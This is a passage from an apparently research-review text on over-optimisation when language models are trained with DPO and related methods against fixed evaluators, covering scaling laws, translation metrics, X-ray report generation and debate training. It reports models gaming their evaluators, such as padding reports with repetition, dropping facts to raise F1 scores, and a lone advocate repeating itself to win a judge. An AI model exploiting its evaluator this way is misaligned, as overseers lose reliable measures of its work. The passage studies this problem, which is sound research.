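| RetPO, TopiOCQA | SFT on the best rewrites | 23.4 → 28.3 reciprocal rank | Rank of the marked passage | Tests with another search method |
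| AdaQR, QReCC | SFT on ChatGPT's rewrites | 45.9 → 52.3 reciprocal rank | Probability of the answer | Marked passages |
| TREC entry | Imitation of the best rewrite | 0.164 → 0.246 NDCG | Retriever and reranker | Organisers' queries and scoring |
| RAG-DDR, Natural Questions, smaller model | SFT on reference answers | 41.8% → 47.0% accuracy | Match with a reference answer | New sets of questions |
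| Training queries | SFT generator | 16.4 → 26.3 reciprocal rank | Reranker | A newly trained search model |
| Montessori-Instruct, one round | Untrained teacher | 50.0% → 54.9% win rate | Loss of the student model | Four other student models |
| Tutor | SFT on GPT-4o's messages | 0.47 → 0.65 predicted correctness | Predictor and GPT-4o | Two human raters |
| Essay feedback | SFT on classmates' comments | 63.1 → 72.4 teaching quality | GPT-4's grade for a simulated revision | A second simulator |

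The three largest relative gains are for training queries, the TREC entry and the tutor, but these rows are also the hardest to interpret. In one, DPO came with more training data for the search model, and in another it came with a different way of adapting the generator. The evaluators used to train the tutor also graded it.

The evidence is strongest for query rewriting. RetPO and AdaQR both improved on SFT by several points, and AdaQR did so with both search methods. The final grades depended on marked passages, not on a language model's judgement. The experiments on training data are the best evidence that a preference can carry over from one downstream system to another. In education, no real student used either trained model, so the experiments can't distinguish a tutor that teaches better from one that asks easier questions.

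## What happens when a generator is trained too hard against a fixed evaluator?

In several of the experiments on queries, tutors and essays, the same evaluator chose the training pairs and graded the trained generator. A rising score can then mean that the texts are improving, or that they fit the evaluator's mistakes more closely. *Over-optimisation* is further training that raises the evaluator's score while performance on the true goal stalls or gets worse.

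The clearest sign is that the two move in opposite directions. Let $\hat{J}(\pi)$ be the average score that the evaluator gives to the texts of a generator $\pi$, and $J(\pi)$ the average true value of those texts. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats the following change from one checkpoint to the next as a signal of over-optimisation:

$$\hat{J}(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat{J}(\pi_t) \quad \text{while} \quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t)$$

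A gap between the evaluator's score and $J$ doesn't by itself show that training has gone too far, because the evaluator may use a more generous scale. If both rise, training is still useful, even if the evaluator's score rises faster. Nobody can measure $J$ exactly, so researchers use an independent measure instead, such as human ratings or a stronger judge model, though these can also have faults.

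### Which errors cause it?

An evaluator with inaccurate scores need not cause over-optimisation if it ranks texts correctly. For example, if it adds 0.2 to every score, the ranking stays the same, so DPO trains on the same preference pairs. The error can even differ between inputs, because each pair compares texts for the same input. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a similar result for best-of-N sampling, which generates N texts and returns the one with the highest score. An evaluator that ranks all texts correctly is always optimal for this purpose, whatever its scores.

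Random errors do more harm, but they don't necessarily cause a decline. If a text's score is its true value plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, texts with higher scores are still better on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected gain in true value is the gain in score multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{variance of the true value}}{\text{variance of the true value} + \text{variance of the noise}}$$

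If true quality and the evaluator's error have equal variances, a text that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Selecting for high scores then improves the texts by less than the rise in scores, but it never makes them worse.

The harmful errors are those that become more common towards the top of the scale. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses how this happens when every answer is either correct or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The means decide whether selection helps when there are only two samples. With a very large number of samples, the highest score comes from the far upper end of one of the distributions, so it comes from the wider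 distribution regardless of the means.

| | Correct answers vary more in score | Wrong answers vary more in score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers score higher on average | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers score higher on average | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards 0% |

Over-optimisation is the case at the top right. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

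$$N^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, this happens at about 7 samples when the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and at about 3,000 when they are 1 and 1.25. In both cases, a correct answer beats a wrong one in over 70% of direct comparisons, so an evaluator's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of how many samples it can choose from before this happens. Yano and colleagues obtained results consistent with the theory from both simulated scores and real reward models' scores.

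### How a rare flaw takes over

Repeated training can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose 1% of the generator's texts have a flaw that makes them worthless, but the evaluator gives them the top score of 1. The other texts have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the evaluator scores them correctly. For each input, the developer samples 16 independent texts and picks the highest-scoring as the winner.

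The winner is flawed whenever at least one of the 16 texts is flawed, which has a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$$

Now suppose that training works perfectly and the next model writes texts exactly like these winners. About 15% of its texts are flawed, so the share of flawed winners in the next round is

$$1 - 0.85^{16} \approx 0.92$$

| Texts | Flawed (%) | Average score | Average true value |
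|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Winners of round 1 | 15 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Winners of round 2 | 92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The score and the true value both improve in the first round. In the second, the score rises by another 0.05, but the true value falls by 0.73.

Milder selection delays the spread of flawed texts but doesn't prevent it. With the best of 4 instead of the best of 16, the share of flawed winners reaches 15% after two rounds and 92% after four. A rarer flaw also takes longer to spread. If only one text in 10,000 is flawed at the start, a developer who reads 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of seeing no flawed text. Even so, with the best of 16, flawed texts make up about a third of the winners in round three and almost all in round four.

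The assumption that the next model copies the winners exactly holds for SFT on the winners with unlimited data, or for an ideal version of DPO with beta at 1 and random losers. With a smaller beta, ideal DPO would go further in a single round. Choosing the lowest-scoring texts as losers also speeds up the spread of flawed texts, because they then appear almost only as winners. Actual training usually stops well short of these limits, and some flaws are harder to learn than others, so the flawed texts would normally take over more slowly.

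### The curve of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure over-optimisation systematically. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the team used 90% of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised texts against each smaller model as a fixed evaluator and used the large model's score as the true reward.

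They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. In both cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the evaluator's score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and evaluator. Roughly, $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ describes the later damage. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 texts. The reward returns to its starting level at a KL divergence of 25.

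The team chose the formula for best-of-n sampling using data on up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000. The prediction held, which makes the formula more convincing than one fitted to all the data afterwards.

Larger evaluators and more training data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. A larger generator started with a higher true reward and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the true reward at any given KL divergence, although the team warns that this result may depend on the settings. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

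Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to texts unlike those the evaluator was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The experiment does not measure any difference between the large reward model and what people want, so it may understate the problem.

### The same pattern in DPO

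DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this makes it safer. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of beta, which gave 63 combinations. SLiC's loss on a pair falls steadily until the margin reaches 1 and is zero from then on. After SFT, each model trained for one pass over 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had compared. GPT-4 Turbo judged how often the trained models' summaries beat human-written ones.

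With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A smaller set of experiments with Gemma 2 2B and a dialogue dataset showed the same trend.

Most models with a small beta, which lets the model move further from its starting point, did best after about a quarter of the data (about 23,000 pairs, or 180 training steps). They then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. The team tested only a few checkpoints in each run, so the true peak may have come earlier or later. But a developer who trained for one full pass, a common default, would have got a worse model than one who stopped much sooner.

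IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two losses and moved less far from the reference model at the same beta. This supports the argument that its finite target restrains the generator better. Larger models were also less prone to over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

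Part of the change during training was towards longer summaries. For each model, Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a new summary predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted it much better in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and better when beta kept the model close to its starting point. They suggest that a model relies more on simple features when it has limited capacity or can't move far from its starting point. Length was not the whole problem, because a version of DPO that corrects for it still over-optimised, possibly more than the ordinary version.

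The usual training statistics were not useful warning signs. Implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the winner has the higher implicit reward, had almost no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO, the correlation was weak and arose only because larger models were better at both. Models of the same size showed no visible relationship. The loss was no better at predicting the win rate. Tang's customer service experiment is consistent with these results.

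Each win rate in these results comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result. GPT-4 Turbo is also a proxy for the true goal. The people who labelled the pairs never saw the new summaries, so nobody knows whether the original evaluator's score would have kept rising. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimisation of a reward is not well defined for methods like DPO. Their results show that further training on the same preferences makes the texts worse according to an independent judge.

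### How can offline DPO over-optimise without the evaluator?

Offline DPO uses the evaluator only before training starts, so the generator can't search for the evaluator's mistakes. Problems arise instead from texts that aren't in the data. The 92,000 pairs of summaries determine at most 92,000 differences in implicit reward, but there are vastly more possible summaries. The loss doesn't directly constrain the model on the others, so its behaviour there depends on how it generalises.

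The DPO loss can be at its minimum even when the generator assigns most of the probability to a response that appears in no pair, as in the earlier example with three responses. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this can still happen when two pairs contradict each other.

They also trained a small network to choose paths through a branching tree, first with SFT on three paths and then on one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths in neither the pair nor the SFT data. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave different results, which is expected if many solutions fit the data equally well.

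A language model usually extrapolates some pattern in the pairs. In an extreme case, a model in the experiment by Geng and colleagues wrote 81 headings, although every label was correct by the chosen standard. More accurate labels can't prevent this kind of over-optimisation, because the labels don't cover responses with 81 headings.

The KL penalty from which DPO is derived should limit such movement, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues on theoretical grounds that it is too weak to prevent overfitting to the preference pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) similarly hypothesises that offline methods over-optimise more easily because their regularisation applies only to old texts, not to what the model currently writes.

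### What changes in online training?

With online training, the evaluator scores the generator's new texts. If the generator starts to write texts with 81 headings, the next preference pairs discourage this if the evaluator gives those texts low scores, but reinforce it if the scores are high. Online training therefore reduces extrapolation errors, but it also gives the generator repeated chances to exploit errors in the evaluator, as in the best-of-16 example.

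Training on new samples helps on balance in many experiments. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared online and offline training on four public datasets. With both methods, performance rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, but online training reached a higher peak on every dataset and generally did better at the same KL divergence.

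Evaluators tend to become less accurate as the generator changes. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected the responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. They classed a response as unfamiliar if it contained a token that was unlikely at that point, given the reward model's training data. The share of unfamiliar responses grew during training. The reward model agreed with a stronger one on 75.9% of pairs of familiar responses but on only 58.1% of pairs of unfamiliar ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

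Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) show in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* how much depends on the evaluator. They used a reward model with 340 billion parameters as the judge and defined the true goal as its score. The judge labelled responses to 120,000 prompts for offline training. For online training, the evaluator was either the judge itself or a reward model they had fitted to the same labelled data. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of the SFT model that training started from.

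| Training | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Offline, Nvidia's loss | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Online, Nvidia's loss, scored by the judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Online, Nvidia's loss, scored by the fitted reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |

Online training was the best option with the judge as evaluator and the worst with the fitted reward model. With the reward model, the evaluator's score kept rising while the judge's score fell. The figures in the last row somewhat overstate performance, because the team used the judge to choose the best checkpoint, and a developer with only the fitted reward model would not have known when to stop training.

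More training was not harmful in itself. When the team repeated online training of the 70-billion-parameter model with the judge as evaluator, the model's win rate on a separate set of prompts rose from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three. The evaluator and the true goal were identical by design in this setup, so the evaluator had no error for the model to exploit.

Most outcome-derived pairs come from an evaluator somewhere between these two cases. A program that checks the rank of a marked passage doesn't become less accurate on unfamiliar queries, as a reward model does. But it measures only part of the true goal, and training can exploit what it leaves out. A learned evaluator can also be retrained as the generator changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, and that the gains began to level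 off after three rounds.

### How far can the generator safely move?

A fixed limit on KL divergence makes little sense if the evaluator is based on 1,000 comparisons in one project and a million in another. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they had no clear formula for the relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one for a simplified model in which the true values of texts are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the dataset has $M$ comparisons, a share $p$ of all texts are possible answers to a given input, and the generator may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true value can't exceed

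$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The formula combines a limit set by $K$ with a limit set by the data. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the mean, and choosing it gives a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$, which explains the first limit. The second is similar, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ texts, of which about $2pM$ are possible answers to the input. Even perfect use of the data can do no better than pick the best of those.

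A KL budget larger than $\log(1 + 2pM)$ therefore brings no further benefit. If $p$ is 0.1, this limit is 5.3 for 1,000 comparisons and 9.9 for 100,000. A hundred times as much data less than doubles the useful budget, and raises the greatest possible gain only from 3.26 to 4.45 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain of the same order, even if the labels are noisy.

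To test the formula, they treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each small model, they found the number of samples at which best-of-N sampling gave the highest true reward. With the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this experiment can't distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$. In tests with larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better. The pattern also held when label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons.

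The theorem explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls. A generator that exceeds the budget gets worse only if moving further also leads it to exploit the evaluator's errors. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and reweighted existing texts, but didn't train a generator. Methods use KL divergence so differently that a developer can't apply a budget from these experiments to a DPO run. The more useful lesson is that the budget should grow very slowly with the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't apply to a program that checks search ranks, because the program wasn't fitted to comparisons and more data wouldn't correct what it leaves out.

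### Training, selection and prompt revision

A developer can over-optimise without changing the generator's weights, either by sampling many texts and keeping the one with the highest score or by revising the prompt until the scores improve. Wahi compares these two methods with training, using an invented example of five texts and two faulty evaluators. Evaluator A overrates two rare texts, and evaluator B overrates the most common one.

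| Text | Starting probability | True value | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true value starts at 0.31. Wahi represents training with the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, lowering beta step by step to 0.05. Selection goes up to the best of 4,096 texts. For prompt revision, Wahi uses a simple formula that can shift probability only in one direction or its opposite, and only by a limited amount. The table shows the resulting average true value.

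| Method | Evaluator A, highest | Evaluator A, at the end | Evaluator B, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompt revision | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With evaluator A, training and selection both improve the texts at first and then over-optimise, while the limited prompt can't make the generator concentrate on the worst of the overrated texts. With evaluator B, the same limit gives no protection because the overrated text is already common. The example doesn't use a real language model, and different numbers could change the order of the methods, so Wahi doesn't rank them by risk.

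The example also shows that a short distance from the starting model isn't always safe. The revised prompt that does so badly with evaluator B has a KL divergence of only 0.44, whereas the best result of training with evaluator A has one of about 1.15. KL divergence does limit how much the evaluator's average error can change. If the errors on individual texts all lie within a range of width $w$, the change is at most

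$$w\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{2}}$$

When scores and true values both lie between 0 and 1, $w$ is at most 2. A KL divergence of 0.02 then limits the change to 0.2, but a divergence of 0.5 allows a change of 1, which is hardly a limit. The bound applies to training, selection and prompt revision if the developer controls the KL divergence of the texts themselves. Restricting the number of edits to a prompt doesn't control this divergence, because a single new line can change most of what a model writes.

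## Where has over-optimisation appeared in applied work?

Gao and colleagues could plot over-optimisation as a curve because they used a large reward model as the ground truth. Developers of systems that translate or write medical reports have no such stand-in. They usually need another measurement, such as human ratings, a different kind of metric or text length, to discover that a system has adapted to its evaluator. The cases below come from translation, radiology and debates between language models. Only some of them involve DPO, but in each a fixed evaluator gave high scores for the wrong reasons.

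### Choosing and grading translations with one metric

Translation developers use automatic metrics to filter training data, choose between outputs and grade the finished system. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) study what happens when developers use the same metric, or a closely related one, for more than one of these purposes. They call the problem *metric interference*. Their experiments used data filtering and output selection, not DPO.

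For output selection, the translation model Tower-v2-7B generated 20 versions of each translation. A metric scored each version against the others as if they were human references, and the team kept the version with the highest average score. The table shows results for English to Chinese. COMET, BLEURT and CometKiwi are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, while chrF counts shared character sequences and BLEU counts shared words.

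| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (ordinary output) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Translations selected using COMET, BLEURT or chrF scored highest on the metric used to select them. Selecting by COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38. This looks like a clear success, because when two ordinary systems differ by more than 1 point on COMET, people normally prefer the higher-scoring one over 90% of the time. But chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75, so the same translations look clearly worse on that metric.

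Pombal and colleagues looked at individual translations to see where the disagreement came from. They first compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement that didn't depend on any metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from selecting with COMET instead, the two metrics still agreed on about 63% of sentences, but for roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

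Grading with a metric that had no part in the selection is a common precaution, but it doesn't help much if the two metrics share the same biases, which is likely when they have similar architectures and training data. For example, selecting translations by BLEURT inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting by COMET did. Selecting by COMET also raised CometKiwi scores, and the shared name suggests that the two metrics are related.

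chrF is a crude measure of quality, so the comparison with human ratings matters more. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion in that comparison, with translations selected by COMET scoring higher on COMET than their human ratings would predict. This shows that the score was inflated, but not that the translations got worse. Earlier studies found that people generally prefer translations selected this way to ordinary output, so the selection may have helped, but by less than the COMET scores suggested.

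Data filtering had milder effects. The team trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by their scores on one of three metrics. Each of these metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the pairs it had selected. But filtering also scored better than random choice on most metrics, including chrF and BLEU, and filtering by CometKiwi improved the scores on all nine metrics in the test. These scores would show a developer that filtering had helped, but not which filter was best.

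DPO is probably closer to filtering than to output selection, because the metric affects the translations only through the model's weights. Pombal and colleagues expect weaker interference in such cases, though they didn't test preference training. Metrics can still disagree after preference training. In the CPO experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, xCOMET-QE rose while chrF fell by almost 2 points for translation out of English. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which re-estimates the inflated score from other metrics.

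### Fluent translations with missing content

The COMET experiments don't identify which features of a translation the metric overrated. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *M²PO* that metrics for grading translations without a reference often give high scores to fluent text that leaves out or invents part of the content. For example, if a sentence says that the new bridge opened in 1950 with a stiffer deck, a fluent translation could omit the deck and score almost as well.

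The team compared two such metrics, XCOMET and KIWI-XXL, with a coverage score, which is Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimate of how much of the source's meaning a translation preserves. The metrics were reliable for translations that preserved almost all or almost none of the meaning. Between about 30% and 80% coverage, they did not rise steadily with coverage, and some badly incomplete translations scored well. The translation model's average log-probability tracked coverage better in this range.

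Their remedy changes the labels. A language model sorts each translation into one of four grades of faithfulness, and the method multiplies the translation's KIWI-XXL score by 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the grade. For example, a fluent translation that scores 90 but loses much of the meaning drops to 27, so it now ranks below a clumsy but complete translation that keeps its score of 75.

The table shows the effect on GemmaX2-28-9B, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, averaged over six translation directions.

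| Training | Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| SFT on the top-ranked translations | 96.81 | 87.79 |
| CPO, pairs ranked by KIWI-XXL | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| M²PO | 97.87 | 89.67 |

CPO with the uncorrected metric also raised coverage. Wang and colleagues say the metric's blind spot leads to reward hacking, but these averages show a smaller improvement rather than a decline. M²PO also uses the model's own confidence, several pairs per sentence and a ranking loss, so the corrected labels may not explain all of its lead. A language model supplied both the faithfulness grades and the coverage scores, so human ratings would make the result more convincing.

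### X-ray reports that became too long

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Asking radiologists to compare thousands of reports would have cost too much, but hospitals already had one radiologist's report for each image. The team sampled four reports per image from CheXagent, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and writes text, and scored each against the radiologist's report. They used the highest-scoring report as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example.

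The team tried two evaluators. GREEN is a language model trained to identify matching findings and clinically significant errors in a report. BERTScore is a general-purpose metric that uses a small neural network to compare the meanings of words, and it has no specific medical knowledge. Each produced nearly 80,000 pairs. The team dropped an image only if all four of its reports had the same score, which happened for 1.6% of images with GREEN and almost never with BERTScore.

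In the preference pairs built with GREEN, the winning reports averaged 56.3 words and the losing reports 52.7. DPO amplified this small difference. The team tried several training settings and at first used GREEN to choose the best. The chosen model's reports averaged 140.2 words, compared with 55.8 before DPO and 58.4 for the radiologists' reports. Most of the added text repeated or paraphrased earlier parts of the same report.

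Because GREEN looks for matching findings, a report may gain by stating a correct finding twice. Hein and colleagues don't establish that this is the mechanism, but the repetition is hard to explain as better medicine. To discourage it, they defined a length-controlled score:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{length of the report} / \text{length of the reference},\ 1)}$$

If the radiologist wrote 60 words and the model wrote 120, the report loses half its GREEN score. A report of 60 words or fewer loses nothing. The team didn't relabel the pairs with this score, because repeating the training would have needed too much computing power. They used it only to choose among models they had already trained. This alone had a large effect:

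| Training | Words, settings chosen by GREEN | Words, settings chosen by LC-GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO with a length adjustment in the loss | 111.5 | 53.5 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 |

Using GREEN as the evaluator caused harm twice, first in labelling the preference pairs and then in selecting the most verbose of the resulting models. Adding a length adjustment to the loss was not enough while the settings were still chosen by GREEN score, because the search favoured an adjustment too weak to work.

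Hein and colleagues then graded the models with CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture and "no finding", from a report and checks them against the labels from the radiologist's report. The figures below are averages of four versions of its F1 score, which combines the share of reported labels that are right with the share of true labels that the report includes. CheXagent-2 is a newer model with 3 billion parameters.

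| Model | Before DPO | DPO, pairs from GREEN | DPO, pairs from BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 47.9 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent-2 | 55.1 | 56.4 | 55.0 |

For CheXagent, the general-purpose metric gave better results than the medical one, GREEN, and this held for the four other training methods that Hein and colleagues tried. The winners picked using each metric scored about equally well on CheXbert, so better winners don't explain the gap. Hein and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation was worse with GREEN. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the results for CheXagent-2, where labelling with GREEN worked better.

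CheXagent-2 also shows that added length is not always a fault. For this model, the reports preferred under GREEN were 19% longer than the rejected ones, a much wider gap than for CheXagent. Yet DPO lengthened its reports only from 46.8 to 60.9 words, even when the settings were selected using GREEN. The original reports were shorter than the radiologists', so most of this increase brought them closer to the radiologists' length.

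The CheXbert figures come from models chosen with the length-controlled score, so they don't show whether the 140-word reports were medically worse. Those models still beat the original CheXagent, and DPO with GREEN's labels was worth doing once the team had limited report length. A radiologist marked up 18 reports on three cases and found repetitions in reports from both versions of CheXagent, and the reports from the GREEN-trained models seemed better overall. Three cases are too little human evidence to settle a disagreement between two metrics.

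### X-ray reports that became too short

LC-GREEN would not have caught the opposite fault. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained another X-ray model, RadVLM, with GRPO. Their evidence therefore comes from reinforcement learning, not DPO. They ran the training with several rewards, all of which compared the model's report with the radiologist's.

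One reward was RadGraph-F1, which extracts clinical facts from the generated and reference reports and measures their overlap. Another was RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph-F1 with CheXbert, BERTScore and a measure of word overlap.

| Reward | Characters per report | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 |
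| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 |

Training on RadGraph-F1 cut the reports to less than half their length. RadGraph-F1 rose by about 1 point, while CheXbert fell by 15 and GREEN by almost 6. This is much clearer over-optimisation than in the COMET case.

An F1 score can rise when a report leaves out correct information. Suppose the radiologist's report contains 10 facts and a model's report contains 12, of which 4 are correct. The model's F1 score is $2 \times 4/(12+10) = 0.36$. A shorter version that keeps only 4 of the model's facts, 3 of them correct, scores $2 \times 3/(4+10) = 0.43$, because it drops seven wrong facts along with one correct one. A model that is often wrong can therefore raise its score by including fewer facts, but the omission would be dangerous if the missing fact were a collapsed lung.

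Oddly, training on RadGraph-F1 raised RadGraph-F1 less than training on any other reward did. This may be partly because the reward required a complete match, while the version of the metric in the table gives partial credit. The model may also have settled on short, safe reports early in training and stopped exploring longer ones.

RadCliQ contains RadGraph-F1 but did not have this effect, presumably because a very short report scores badly on its other parts. The CheXbert score rose to 57.0, but this is not independent evidence because CheXbert is also part of RadCliQ. GREEN, which is not part of RadCliQ, rose from 29.1 to 32.7. Gundersen and colleagues say the models trained on other rewards may have slightly higher GREEN scores because their reports are longer, citing the problem that Hein and colleagues found.

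### Persuading a judge, with and without an opponent

Unlike a metric, a judge model can compare arguments from opposing sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested whether this makes a fixed evaluator harder to exploit. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B to persuade a judge, either in a debate or as a lone advocate.

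The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One copy of the model defended the correct answer and another defended a tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech, saw the opponent's opening and then gave a second speech. The judge saw only the speeches, including any quotations from the story, and stated how confident it was in each answer. A lone advocate also gave two speeches but had no opponent, and its assigned answer was correct half the time.

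The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone advocate 72% of the time, although the advocate was right only 50% of the time. Using a judge that agreed so readily would have made the comparison unfair to the lone advocate.

To build the preference pairs, the team had the model write two versions of its opening speech, then two versions of the second speech after each, giving four possible endings. Suppose the judge's final confidence in the model's side is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two endings that follow the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that follow the other. Each opening is scored by the average of its endings, so the openings score 0.7 and 0.4 and form one pair. The two second speeches after each opening form another pair, making three in all. Both texts in every pair defend the same answer, so DPO can't lower the loss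 just by favouring the easier side.

Arnesen and colleagues used almost the same loss as Nvidia's reward-aware loss, plus a small SFT term. The soft labels were based on the difference in confidence, which they multiplied by 7 for debates, so the gap of 0.3 between the openings gives a soft label of 89%. They collected about 7,500 pairs in each of two rounds.

Training made both kinds of speaker more persuasive. The debater's estimated win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the share of cases in which the judge sided with the lone advocate rose from 36% to about 50%. The judge's accuracy on debates rose by 4 percentage points. With a lone advocate, it showed no such trend. (A perfect judge would side with the advocate half the time, so the rise to 50% is not by itself a sign of deception.)

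The debaters were trained only to win, not to help the judge find the right answer, but their speeches still became more informative. After DPO, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The lone advocate's speeches contained 70% fewer, though this figure varied a lot, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The judge apparently rewarded the lone advocate for repeating itself with little new evidence.

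As an independent check, an unmodified GPT-4o served as a second judge. Across training checkpoints, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For lone advocates, the correlation was only 0.51, so much of what they had learned was specific to one judge.

### What does the opponent change?
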